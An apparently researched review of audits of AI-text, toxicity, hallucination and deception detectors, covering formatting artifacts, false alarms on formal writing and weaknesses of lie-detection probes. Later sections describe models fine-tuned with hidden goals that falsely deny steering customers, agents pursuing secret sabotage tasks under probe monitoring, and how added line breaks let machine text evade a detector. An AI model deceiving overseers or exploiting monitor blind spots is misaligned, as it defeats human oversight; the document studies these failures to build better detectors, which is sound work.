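Wang and colleagues knew that repeated newlines and bullet points in machine texts could reveal the label. They analysed which words influenced their detectors and concluded that the detectors had not overfitted to artifacts. Three years later, in *Measuring Artifact Reliance in Machine-Generated Text Detectors*, Voznyuk and Grabovoy (2026) found a very strong artifact in the spaces between words in M4's human-written abstracts. An analysis of words would probably miss it.

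The human abstracts still had the line breaks from their source files, with a median line length of 76 characters, while the machine abstracts were mostly unbroken blocks of text. In M4, every human abstract contained a double space, compared with 2.2% of the machine ones. On a later dataset derived from M4, a rule based only on the presence of a double space was 99% accurate.

Voznyuk and Grabovoy examined ten sets of scientific documents from six published resources. They trained a logistic regression on 27 superficial features, such as sentence length and the rates of punctuation marks, digits and line breaks. None of the features identified particular words. They then tried only four formatting features: the rates of line breaks, repeated spaces, curly quotation marks and long dashes.

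The table gives results for seven of the ten sets. Macro-F1 is the average over the two labels of the F1 score, which combines precision and recall. A classifier that gives every text the same label scores 0.333 on balanced data, and a perfect one scores 1. AUROC is the probability that a random machine text gets a higher score than a random human one, so random guessing gives 0.5.

| Documents | 27 features (macro-F1) | 27 features, after normalising the format | Four formatting features (AUROC) |
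|---|---|---|---|
| SemEval-2024, arXiv abstracts | 0.997 | 0.729 | 0.997 |
| M4, arXiv abstracts | 0.995 | 0.746 | 0.996 |
| COLING-2025, arXiv abstracts | 0.951 | 0.752 | 0.943 |
| M4, peer reviews | 0.959 | 0.954 | 0.822 |
| IDMGSP, paper introductions | 0.907 | 0.888 | 0.785 |
| GPABench2, computer science abstracts | 0.940 | 0.938 | 0.547 |
| CHEAT, computer science abstracts | 0.833 | 0.831 | 0.519 |

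Normalising means replacing line breaks and repeated spaces with single spaces, and curly quotation marks and long dashes with plain ones. It lowers the classifier's score by 0.20 to 0.27 on the arXiv abstracts and has almost no effect elsewhere.

GPABench2 and CHEAT remain easy to classify after normalisation, largely because human and machine abstracts differ in average word length. Voznyuk and Grabovoy count this as a legitimate difference in style. But ChatGPT wrote all the machine texts in both collections, so word length could fail to identify text from other generators.

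On the arXiv sets, the simple classifier with 27 features beat the three detectors in the main comparison, which scored at most 0.868. According to the paper's abstract, it beat every detector tested, but a RoBERTa that Voznyuk and Grabovoy fine-tuned later in the paper matched or beat it, scoring 0.995 to 0.997. DeBERTa, trained in the same way, scored only 0.687 to 0.773. Its tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens, discards line breaks and repeated spaces, so DeBERTa could not learn the cue. A model's rank on these benchmarks would therefore depend partly on its tokenizer.

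### Re-wrapping abstracts without changing a word

To find out whether existing detectors use the cue, Voznyuk and Grabovoy edited the texts. Their format counterfactuals change only spacing and punctuation style, and a program checks that every letter and digit stays the same. For each dataset, they measured the typical line lengths, double spaces, quotation marks and dashes of the human texts and imposed this human format on 500 machine texts. As a placebo, they imposed the machine format on the same 500. If s is the detector's score for "machine", the effect of the format is

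Δ = average of [s(text in machine format) − s(text in human format)]

They tested three public detectors, none of them trained on these benchmarks. The ranges below cover the three sets of arXiv abstracts, and the last two columns are corrected for the placebo:

| Detector | Machine abstracts caught before editing | Correct decisions reversed | Average drop in score (Δ) |
|---|---|---|---|
| chatgpt-detector-roberta | 32–44% | 42–58% | 0.20 to 0.27 |
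| OpenAI's GPT-2 detector | 38–51% | 23–35% | 0.12 to 0.14 |
| RADAR | 23–33% | 5–18% | −0.02 to 0.01 |

According to the paper's abstract, re-wrapping "reverses 20-27%" of a public detector's correct decisions. In the detailed results, however, 0.20 to 0.27 is the average drop in the first detector's score, and the share of its correct decisions that flip is about twice as large. Voznyuk and Grabovoy rely more on the drop in score because it covers all 500 texts, while the flips come only from the minority of texts that the detector originally caught, and those texts may be unusual.

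The IDMGSP introductions are a good check because some of the machine texts have line breaks and none of the human texts do. As expected, the effect on chatgpt-detector-roberta reversed, to −0.17. The only plausible explanation seems to be that the detector responds to the format itself.

Line breaks make a detector more likely to classify a text as human, but removing them has little effect. Imposing the machine format on correctly classified human texts changed at most 2% of any detector's decisions. A person could often get a machine-written abstract past the first detector by adding line breaks.

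### Normalising the format before training

Voznyuk and Grabovoy fine-tuned RoBERTa on each of the ten sets and tested it on the other nine, with and without normalising the format first. In a third version, they also gave less weight to training examples that the superficial features classified correctly (macro-F1):

| Training | Same dataset | Other datasets | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original format | 0.981 | 0.662 | 0.320 |
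| Normalised | 0.907 | 0.692 | 0.216 |
| Normalised and reweighted | 0.836 | 0.657 | 0.179 |

Normalisation narrowed the gap by a third, or 0.104. Lower scores on the same dataset account for 0.074 of that, and better scores on other datasets account for 0.030. The drop on the same dataset is no real loss, because those scores depended on line breaks. Still, the size of the gap is a poor measure of progress, since the reweighted models have the smallest gap and the worst scores in both columns.

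Normalisation helped detectors trained on the arXiv abstracts much more. On four benchmarks unrelated to M4, they scored 0.333 before normalisation, which means they gave every text the same label, and averaged 0.652 after it. That is still far too low to justify accusing anyone of cheating. The paper calls all four benchmarks "format-clean", but one of them, IDMGSP, is not.

Reweighting failed because superficial features predicted the labels of the arXiv abstracts with about 99% confidence, so nearly every example lost nearly all its weight. Product of experts has the same limitation. Normalisation doesn't need examples in which the cue and the label disagree, but it requires knowing what the cue is.

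### Comparing the families on new data

Voznyuk and Grabovoy's results give some support to zero-shot scores. Fast-DetectGPT scored between 0.786 and 0.998 on the ten sets, and on each it beat a DeBERTa fine-tuned on that set. However, the DeBERTa was a weak baseline. A RoBERTa trained on GPABench2's computer science abstracts scored 0.995 on them, compared with 0.984 for Fast-DetectGPT. Voznyuk and Grabovoy also did not try format counterfactuals on any zero-shot detector. Zero-shot scores may also depend on formatting, because a language model assigns probabilities to line breaks as well as words.

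Baidya and colleagues' results are more favourable to fine-tuning. They used two datasets of answers to questions, HC3 (people and ChatGPT) and ELI5 (people and the open model Mistral-7B), and matched human and machine answers for length. The figures are AUROC:

| Detector | Tested on HC3: trained on HC3 | Tested on HC3: trained on ELI5 | Tested on ELI5: trained on ELI5 | Tested on ELI5: trained on HC3 |
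|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa | 0.999 | 0.966 | 1.000 | 0.974 |
| ELECTRA | 0.997 | 0.932 | 0.998 | 0.960 |
| BERT | 0.995 | 0.908 | 0.994 | 0.949 |
| DeBERTa | 0.991 | 0.889 | 0.953 | 0.876 |
| Decision trees using over 60 features of style | 1.000 | 0.904 | 0.997 | 0.863 |
| GPT-2 perplexity, no training | 0.910 | 0.910 | 0.907 | 0.907 |

Every trained detector got worse on the other dataset, but RoBERTa and ELECTRA still beat perplexity there. The test was fairly easy, since 69% of the questions in HC3 come from the same Reddit community as ELI5, so the subject matter mostly stayed the same and the main change was the generator.

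AUROC measures only how well a detector ranks texts, so a detector with a high AUROC can still misclassify many of them. The RoBERTa trained on HC3 had an AUROC of 0.974 on ELI5 but an accuracy of 80%, because it gave many human answers a high score. DeBERTa's accuracy was 57%. GPT-2 perplexity reached 84% accuracy, but with a threshold chosen using the test labels, which a real user would not have.

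Detectors perform worse when the domain changes more. In *Why AI-Generated Text Detection Fails*, Pudasaini, Lillis and colleagues (2026) trained classifiers on 30 linguistic features of texts from the PAN benchmark, whose human texts are largely fiction. One classifier's F1 fell from 96.9 on PAN to 67.2 on COLING, whose human texts include Wikipedia articles and Reddit posts. The same kind of classifier trained on COLING scored about 78.5 on both. The most influential features differed markedly between the two datasets. The best PAN-trained classifier missed few texts by DeepSeek V3.2 and Gemini 3 Pro but failed on those by GPT-5.2.

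### False alarms on predictable writing

Detectors that score a text's probability avoid the cues of a labelled dataset, but predictability is also only a cue, since people can write predictably too. Smirnov (2026) argues in *Amplifying, Not Learning* that both these detectors and those trained on labelled data mostly measure typicality, meaning how predictable a text is to a language model. On this account, typicality lets detectors recognise text from new generators but also makes them flag careful human writing as machine-written.

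Smirnov's main detector, a fine-tuned ELECTRA, flagged 70% of formal essays by native English-speaking students and 33.5% of New York Times articles at its default threshold. It gave the median essay a 99.5% probability of being machine-written. The median was only 10.5% for text a language model had produced at high temperature, a setting that makes improbable words more common.

In experiments, changing how typical texts were also changed how they were classified. Raising the sampling temperature caused 86 of 100 previously detected machine texts to be classified as human. Correcting the grammar of essays by non-native speakers raised their detector scores by 0.15 to 0.21.

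Smirnov also trained a probe on ELECTRA's activations before any fine-tuning. Its AUROC on new generators was 0.752, compared with 0.831 for the fine-tuned detector, so about three quarters of the detector's above-chance performance was achievable without fine-tuning. When Smirnov compared only human and machine texts that were equally typical, as measured inside the detector, AUROC on new generators fell from 0.85 to 0.58.

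The theory of hypothesis testing explains why plain perplexity has this weakness. The best way to decide between two sources is to compare p(text | machine) with p(text | human), but perplexity substitutes for only the first. A machine might well write a formal essay, but so might a good student, and perplexity does not account for the student.

Predictability may also explain the well-known finding that detectors often mistake non-native speakers' writing for machine-written text. *Computational Approaches to Understanding Large Language Model Impact on Writing* (2025) describes tests in which detectors flagged more than half of a set of essays by non-native speakers but almost none by American eighth-graders. The flagged essays had low perplexity, and detectors flagged them less after ChatGPT enriched their vocabulary. Smirnov's grammar corrections had the opposite effect, but the results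 are compatible because rarer words make a text less predictable, while correct grammar makes it more predictable. According to *The Misclassification of Autistic Writing as AI-Generated* (2026), Turnitin, which sells a detector, replied that its false alarms differed significantly between native and non-native writers only in texts under 300 words.

### Smirnov's impossibility result

Smirnov then argues that no adjustment can remove these false alarms without making detectors worse at recognising new generators. The mathematical part of the argument concerns a detector that uses only a text's typicality, s, and flags the text when s is above a threshold. The share of machine texts the detector must catch determines the threshold, and the threshold determines how many texts by each group of writers it flags. Recalibration can therefore reduce false alarms only by making the detector miss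 more machine texts.

Let δ be the total variation distance between the values of s for machine texts and for formal human texts. This is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two groups give to any set of values. Whatever set of values a detector flags,

share of machine texts caught − share of formal human texts flagged ≤ δ

If δ were 0.3, a detector that caught 90% of machine-written texts would also flag at least 60% of formal human-written ones.

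The inequality is correct and follows almost directly from the definition of δ. It applies to real detectors only on the premise that they use nothing but typicality. Smirnov's evidence for this premise is good on familiar data, where a single direction in the detector's activations is enough to reproduce its decisions, but new data requires three to ten directions. The premise is therefore weakest for the unfamiliar generators that the conclusion is about.

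Smirnov also proves that a detector can escape the limit by using information other than typicality. The claim that this information doesn't help with new generators is based on experiments, and Smirnov accepts that the general claim is not a theorem. On new generators, the information that fine-tuning added to typicality had an AUROC of only 0.55 to 0.60, and none of six kinds of intervention removed the false alarms without making something else worse. *Breaking the Generator Barrier* (2026) trained detectors with one group of generators left out at a time and reports consistent gains on all the groups left out, so better training may still find signals that transfer.

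Several of Smirnov's own results show ways to reduce the problem:

- Fast-DetectGPT and Binoculars tended to rate formal human writing as less machine-like than informal writing, because they correct for how predictable a text would be anyway. Simpler probability scores did the reverse.
- A detector based on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model flagged 61% of New York Times articles by default. Changing the threshold cut this to 16% while it still caught 90% of machine texts.
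- Adding labelled formal essays to the training data of one detector cut false alarms on such essays from 68% to 42%, although labelling one group's texts sometimes raised false alarms for another.

Binoculars may trade detection of text from new generators for fairness. In one comparison, it caught 16% of such texts, while a trained classifier with the same false-alarm rate caught 97%. Smirnov also plots 56 deployed detectors and finds none that is both fair to formal writers and good with new generators. But one detector missed the fairness cut-off by less than 0.005, and the plot excludes 20 detectors that did badly on both measures, which makes any trade-off look stronger.

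An independent study suggests that detectors do not all measure the same thing. Park, Jeong and Kim (2026), in *Style as a Confound*, ran 13 detectors on 135,389 academic manuscripts by non-native speakers, before and after professional editing by people. These are some of the false-alarm rates for manuscripts from 2018–2022, before ChatGPT could have played much part in them:

| Detector | Family | Original flagged (%) | Edited flagged (%) |
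|---|---|---|---|
| Log-rank | Zero-shot | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| Fast-DetectGPT | Zero-shot | 25.2 | 31.6 |
| Binoculars | Zero-shot | 0.0 | 0.1 |
| OpenAI's GPT-2 detector | Fine-tuned | 93.1 | 93.9 |
| RADAR | Fine-tuned | 88.3 | 86.4 |
| MAGE | Fine-tuned | 16.7 | 7.6 |

The same edits moved Fast-DetectGPT's scores toward "machine-written" and MAGE's away from it, which suggests that the detectors don't all measure typicality. The rates are weak evidence of which detector is best, because Park and colleagues used each one's default settings and included no texts known to be machine-written, so a detector that never flagged anything would have scored perfectly.

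Zero-shot detectors can also fail on machine text that is unusually varied, because many of them assume that human writing is more diverse. *When Personalization Tricks Detectors* (2025) found that text written in a personal style could reverse the decisions of zero-shot detectors.

### Better tests for detectors

One easy practice these audits support is publishing the score of a classifier that uses only superficial features with every new dataset, as Voznyuk and Grabovoy recommend. Across their ten datasets, the format edits generally reversed more of chatgpt-detector-roberta's correct decisions where this score was higher (rank correlation 0.94). The score did not predict how badly detectors trained on a dataset would perform on other data (−0.16), so it cannot replace testing on new data.

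Researchers can also give human and machine texts the same format before releasing or training on them. It makes sense to format a finished detector's inputs the same way, so that changing line breaks can't change the result.

Tests on new data are more informative when they separate the possible causes of failure. *Explaining Generalization of AI-Generated Text Detectors Through Linguistic Analysis* (2026) changes the prompt, the generator and the dataset one at a time. *A Systematic Analysis of Linguistic Features in AI-Generated English Text Detection* (2026) includes a harder test that leaves one domain and one family of generators out of training. Ten domains and seven families give 70 such combinations.

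Detectors need to be tested on more than one new domain, because results vary with both the training and the test domain. In *C-HAT-Bench* (2026), a Chinese detector trained on news averaged 87% on other domains. The same detector trained on questions and answers averaged 80%, but scored only 62% on legal texts.

Auditors should fix the detector's threshold before the test, as it would be in use, and report the false-alarm rate separately for formal, informal and non-native writers. An average over all human texts could look acceptable even if most of the false alarms came from one of these groups.

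## Audits of detectors of toxicity, hallucination and deception

Toxicity, hallucination and deception are harder to label than machine authorship. Whether a slur is an insult depends on who is speaking to whom. A hallucination, a fluent answer that is false or invented, can look exactly like a correct answer. A deceptive statement is one that the model represents as false, so labeling it requires knowledge of the model as well as the text. A detector of any of these properties can score well by learning an easier feature that usually occurs with it.

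### Identity terms, dialect and slurs

In *Measuring and Mitigating Unintended Bias in Text Classification* (2018), Dixon and colleagues found that a toxicity classifier gave high scores to harmless sentences containing words such as "gay". These words were often used as insults in the training comments, so they predicted the label. Adding harmless text that contained these words reduced the problem. In *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* (2019), Sap and colleagues traced a bias against African American English partly to the annotators, who were more likely to label tweets in that dialect offensive. Adding more tweets would not correct this, since annotators would mislabel those too. Annotators labelled fewer of the tweets offensive when the researchers pointed out the dialect.

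*Lost in Moderation* (2025) describes a 2024 audit that used more than five million queries to test five commercial detectors. The table shows the percentage of harmless texts that each detector flagged. ToxiGen and SBIC contain mostly implicit hate speech, and the other two datasets mostly explicit hate speech.

| Service | ToxiGen | SBIC | CivilComments | HateXplain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 7.2 | 12.9 | 7.5 | 44.2 |
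| Google | 39.1 | 50.3 | 58.4 | 76.8 |
| Microsoft | 16.4 | 32.0 | 20.4 | 61.2 |
| OpenAI | 5.6 | 9.0 | 17.1 | 41.1 |
| Perspective | 1.2 | 21.8 | 3.3 | 42.3 |

A service's false-positive rate depends so much on the dataset that a single rate reveals little about how well the service works. Perspective's rate on ToxiGen was only 1.2%, but it also missed 75% of the hateful texts there, so the low rate doesn't show that it distinguishes hateful from harmless text well.

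These rates also don't show which cue the detectors use, but identity terms are an obvious candidate. In HateXplain, 85% of the sentences containing a neutral word for a minority group are labeled hate speech, so a detector trained on similar data would do better in training by treating the word itself as evidence of hate. To test this, the auditors swapped neutral words for minority groups with words for the corresponding majority, in Dixon and colleagues' sentence templates and in HateXplain posts. Words for LGBTQ people raised the hate score in every service, and "gay" raised it by an average of 0.24 on a scale from 0 to 1. Words for Latinos mostly lowered it. OpenAI's service seemed the least biased.

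The auditors also read 928 false alarms. A neutral identity term seemed to be the only trigger in 6% of Perspective's false alarms and 27% of Microsoft's. Dialect explained 1% to 7%, depending on the service. That share also depends on how much dialect the datasets contain, so it doesn't measure the size of the bias.

Platforms are moving to language models that apply a written policy. Chance and Chang (2026), in *Policy Over Purpose*, tested whether such models can distinguish derogatory uses of a slur from reclaimed ones, as when people use a slur for their own group with pride. Each of their 300 posts contains one of three slurs, and at least five members of the affected community judged whether its use was derogatory or reclaimed. Because every post contains a slur, a detector that relies on the slur alone cannot tell the two uses apart.

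All eight language models, four of them built for moderation, agreed poorly with the annotators (κ between −0.10 and 0.30, where 0 is chance). About 59% of the posts were reclaimed uses. Only GPT-4o and OpenAI's moderation model were more accurate than always answering "reclaimed", and only with extra definitions in the prompt. WildGuard flagged every reclaimed post and nearly every derogatory one, partly because its developers built it for a different task, screening requests to chatbots.

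Adding definitions to the prompt helped some models and hurt others. ShieldGemma, a moderation model from Google, improved the most. Adding a statement that reclaimed language does not violate the policy lowered the model's estimated probability of a violation by 0.13 for reclaimed posts and 0.06 for derogatory ones. Chance and Chang conclude that the model became more lenient without getting better at telling the two apart. However, the larger drop for reclaimed posts suggests that it may also have become slightly better at distinguishing them.

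The models in this audit, such as GPT-4o and Llama 3.1, date from 2024, and newer ones may do better. Balanced training data can reduce a model's reliance on a cue that someone has identified, as last-layer retraining did for identity terms in CivilComments. But it can't help when a post doesn't indicate who is speaking.

### Confident answers about unknown people

Most hallucination detectors look for signs that a model is unsure, such as low probabilities for its words or different answers to the same question. Others use a probe on the model's activations. *When Bias Pretends to Be Truth* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2025) found that both approaches fail when a strong association supports the false answer.

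They invented 20,000 people with attributes such as a birthplace and an employer. With probability ρ, a person's surname determined the attribute; otherwise the attribute was random. They trained small language models on biographies of half of these people. To test the detectors, they asked the models for the birthplaces of 2,000 people from the biographies, then changed the middle names to create people who were not in the biographies and asked again. A good detector would accept the first set of answers and reject the second. Some detectors did this well when ρ was 0, but most failed when it was 0.9.

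To see why confidence fails, suppose there are 100 possible birthplaces. A model that has learned the surname rule but knows nothing else about a person should give the expected birthplace a probability of

ρ + (1 − ρ)/100

This probability is 0.01 when ρ is 0 and 0.901 when ρ is 0.9. For a person whose biography the model has memorised, it is close to 1 in both cases. The gap that the detector relies on therefore shrinks from 0.99 to 0.10, and ordinary noise can hide it.

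The model in this example isn't overconfident, because its guess would be right for 90% of new people generated in the same way. Its confidence reflects how likely the answer is given everything it has learned, not whether it has learned that particular fact.

Wang and colleagues prove a related result for kernel regression, a simpler method that behaves like a very wide neural network. In one part of their data, the label takes its usual value, +1 or −1, 99% of the time, so it averages 0.98 or −0.98. In another part, the label is random and averages 0. They consider models that fit every training example exactly and still predict well on new ones. Such a model's output on a new example from the regular part approaches 0.98 or −0.98. A detector will accept that example as known if it accepts any output whose absolute value exceeds a fixed threshold below 0.98. A model that only memorised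 its training data would avoid this problem but could not generalise.

The theorem does not cover probes. They probably fail because a surname produces similar activations whether the model is recalling a birthplace or guessing it.

Training the models to answer "I don't know" about unknown people also worked less well as ρ rose. The models refused fewer questions about unknown people and more about known ones. Models with a billion parameters had the same problem as those with 100 million.

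Nobody knows ρ for real training data, so Wang and colleagues used Wikipedia as a substitute. They gave several models questions from SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, and calculated

J = (articles that mention both the question's entities and the answer's) / (articles that mention either)

They sorted the answers into five groups by J. In groups with higher J, the models, including GPT-5 and DeepSeek-V3, reported more confidence and repeated their answers more consistently. On two open models, every detector got worse as J rose, and most were barely better than chance in the top group.

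One question was which academic society elected the computer scientist Sarita Adve in 2020. The model answered the Association for Computing Machinery, but the correct answer is the American Academy of Arts and Sciences. J for "computer scientist" is 0.0785 with the wrong society and 0.0099 with the right one.

The SimpleQA results are correlational. Correct answers also often appear in the same articles as the question's subject, and the groups may differ in other ways, such as how famous their subjects are. The experiment with planted surnames gives better evidence of causation, but both experiments support reporting a detector's performance separately for strongly associated answers.

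### Honest text that sets off deception probes

Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, tested two probes that Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues had trained on Llama 3.3 70B. One had learned from statements that followed an instruction to be honest or deceptive, and the other from role-play in which a character had a reason to lie. The new tests contained only texts that Gupta and colleagues counted as honest, although many were false or repeated someone else's lie. In one, the model is an actor rehearsing a student's excuse for late work, "My grandmother had urgent surgery last week." The table shows the share that each probe flagged as deceptive:

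| Honest task | Instruction probe | Role-play probe |
|---|---|---|
| Sarcasm, a "wrong answers only" game, counterfactuals, reciting a line | 87–100% | 87–100% |
| Speaking as a visiting alien, paraphrasing, translating | Under 36% | Under 36% |
| Speaking as a medieval peasant | 4% | 96% |

The recitals, paraphrases and translations all reuse lies from the role-play data, but only the recitals consistently trigger the probes. The model plays a character in the recitals but works as a writing assistant or translator in the other two tasks, which suggests that the probes respond more to role-play than to the content of a lie. The comparison is imperfect because the paraphrases and translations also contain honest commentary, such as "Here's a paraphrased version", and each score is an average over the whole response. The alien's rate may be low simply because some of its answers are true.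 In the published example, it correctly names Russia as the largest country.

All of these rates depend on the threshold. They show that the probes would raise many false alarms if used this way, but they don't show whether real lies would score even higher.

Deception probes may also rely on the instruction to deceive. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) describes a control experiment in which the responses made no claims that could be true or false. Probes still distinguished honest instructions from deceptive ones, so a high score on data containing such instructions does not prove that a probe detects lies.

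### Truth against likelihood, belief and compliance

von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, looked for the cues behind such failures. In the data used to train probes, a true answer is often also the more likely one, the one that fits the beliefs of the character the model is playing, and the one that complies with its instructions. Any of these may be easier to learn than truth, and lying was among the weakest features in the August 2026 comparison of 37 features.

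For each cue, they built a test in which it points away from the truth:

- Likelihood: the prompt contains examples in which wrong answers earn points, so another wrong answer becomes more likely than the right one.
- Belief: the model plays someone who privately holds a false belief, such as that 7 × 6 = 13, and who may or may not express it.
- Compliance: the prompt asks for 7 + 6 in square brackets, and the choice is between "(13)" and "[11]".

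They also had models play 15 characters with false beliefs, such as a flat-earther and a medieval physician. In one version, true answers follow an ordinary assistant prompt and false ones follow the character's prompt, so the prompt alone reveals the label. In a harder version, both answers follow the character's prompt. The table gives AUROC on Llama 3.3 70B for the new probe and five earlier ones, where 0 means that the probe ranks every false answer as more truthful than every true one:

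| What the probe learned from | Different prompts | Same prompt | Likelihood | Belief | Compliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True and false statements in a chat | 0.899 | 0.885 | 1.000 | 0.791 | 0.105 |
| Honest and dishonest instructions | 0.862 | 0.438 | 0.399 | 0.747 | 0.170 |
| Role-play with a reason to lie | 0.941 | 0.819 | 0.720 | 0.640 | 0.393 |
| Answers to "Did you lie?" | 0.901 | 0.328 | 1.000 | 0.993 | 0.141 |
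| Paired answers to the same prompt | 0.906 | 0.901 | 0.639 | 1.000 | 0.032 |
| New probe | 0.980 | 0.976 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

The "Did you lie?" probe appears to work well when the two answers follow different prompts, but it does worse than chance when they follow the same prompt. On the compliance test, all five earlier probes tended to score the wrong answer as more truthful than the right one when only the wrong answer was in the correct brackets.

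The new probe was trained on much the same data as the one in the first row, plus a third topic and questions with prompts that call for the wrong answer. Those questions are still labeled by factual correctness, so the truthful answer is now unlikely and goes against the prompt. Von Klinski and colleagues acknowledge that perfect scores on the likelihood and compliance tests are unsurprising after such training. The rise from 0.885 to 0.976 on the character test is more impressive, because the training data contained no such characters. Other cues evidently remain, since on another model, Gemma 4, the "Did you lie?" probe was nearly perfect on all three cue tests but scored 0.171 when both answers followed the character's prompt.

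The two sets of stress tests define lying differently. von Klinski and colleagues count a flat-earther's false claims as lies, because the model would contradict them when speaking as the ordinary assistant, and a user might believe them. Gupta and colleagues count a medieval peasant's false claims as honest, because the model is openly playing a part. A probe that was perfect by the first standard would raise false alarms by the second. No training data can settle which definition to use, so developers have to choose one before they select their negative examples.

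### What the October 2026 probes had to generalise to

Gupta and colleagues recommend matching deceptive and honest examples on topic, length, tone and style, and adding honest examples that superficially resemble deceptive ones. *Telling FIBS* (Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues, 2026) applies much of this advice on a large scale. Its dataset, FIBS, has 163,016 transcripts from 28 sources, half of them honest and half deceptive, with controls for length and number of messages. FIBS targets knowing falsehoods, which are statements that the model believes to be false, whatever the model's intent.

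About three quarters of the transcripts end with an added follow-up question, such as "Did you answer accurately?" This gives four combinations:

| First answer | Reply to the follow-up | Label of the reply |
|---|---|---|
| Honest | Yes | Honest |
| Honest | No | Falsehood |
| False | Yes | Falsehood |
| False | No | Honest |

If the four combinations are equally common, neither an earlier lie nor the word "yes" predicts the label on its own. A probe has to combine them, as in a competency problem.

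Hollinsworth and colleagues then tested their probes on AI agents with a secret second task, such as sabotage. After each step, they inserted a question about whether the agent had done anything the user did not ask for, and compared the probe's scores for the answers "No" and "Yes". The best probes reached an AUROC of 0.987 on SHADE-Arena and 0.980 on BashArena, two collections of agent tasks. The strongest language models that read the agent's actions scored 0.977 and 0.976.

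This is a real change of task, and some of the negatives are well chosen. They include steps an agent took before starting its secret task, when the secret instruction was already in the prompt, so a probe that detected only the instruction would flag those steps too. Performance in use might be slightly worse than this result. For BashArena, the researchers chose a question that specifically mentions "a hidden side task" because vaguer ones caused false alarms in long runs. They also set the thresholds for their detection rates using the test's own negatives.

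Their tests with hidden goals separate lying from wording more completely. They fine-tuned a model to steer enterprise customers towards a fictional cloud provider and deny doing so, but to behave normally with free users. The probe caught 94% of the false denials to enterprise customers at a false-positive rate of 2%, and flagged only 2% of the true denials to free users. The same weights produced both sets of denials, and a false denial cannot be identified from its wording. However, the model had been fine-tuned to make the false denials, so the probe may have responded partly to the effects of that training.

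Results were mixed for seven other models with hidden goals. Across all eight models, the probe's AUROC was above 0.90 for five, 0.81 and 0.83 for two, and 0.63 for one. A much simpler method, comparing the probabilities the model itself assigned to admitting and denying a lie, did about as well, with a median AUROC of 0.913 compared with 0.908 for the probe.

The negative examples in these tests are honest work, truthful answers and true denials. They include no sarcasm, games or recitals, so the results do not show that training on FIBS would fix the false alarms that Gupta and colleagues found. Hollinsworth and colleagues warn that false positives may be a problem in real use.

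Performance on SHADE-Arena kept improving as the training set grew from 3,000 to 153,000 transcripts, but every version drew on all 28 sources, so the experiment does not show the effect of varying the sources. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) provides better evidence that variety matters. The researchers trained probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. They found that probes trained on short prompts did not carry over well to long ones, and that broad generalisation required diverse training data as well as a suitable probe design. Their training data also included "hard negatives", harmless requests that resemble attacks.

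*Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples* (Tyagi and Heimersheim, 2026), also posted in October 2026, has a more optimistic title than its tests justify. Tyagi and Heimersheim trained probes on one to ten examples of spam or dishonesty and many negatives. The extra negatives raised AUROC by about 0.05 on both tasks compared with using equal numbers of positives and negatives. But they tested the dishonesty probes only on new examples from the training benchmark, so the probes could have succeeded by using cues specific to it. The only test on data from a different source applied probes trained on spam emails to text messages. There, the extra negatives raised AUROC by only 0.012 and slightly lowered the share of spam caught at a strict threshold.

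Tyagi and Heimersheim also had a language model write additional positive examples. Doubling the number of positives this way helped about as much as doubling the real ones. Multiplying the number by 10 or 20 made the probes worse, and the researchers suspect that the probes began to learn the language model's style as a new cue.

A detector with a high AUROC can also miss many cases when false alarms must be rare. *AgentDecept* (2026) reports an AUROC of 0.979 for a probe that detects falsification by AI agents. The probe caught 57% of the runs that contained falsification when the threshold was set to flag 2% of neutral turns, and 19% when it was set to flag 1%.
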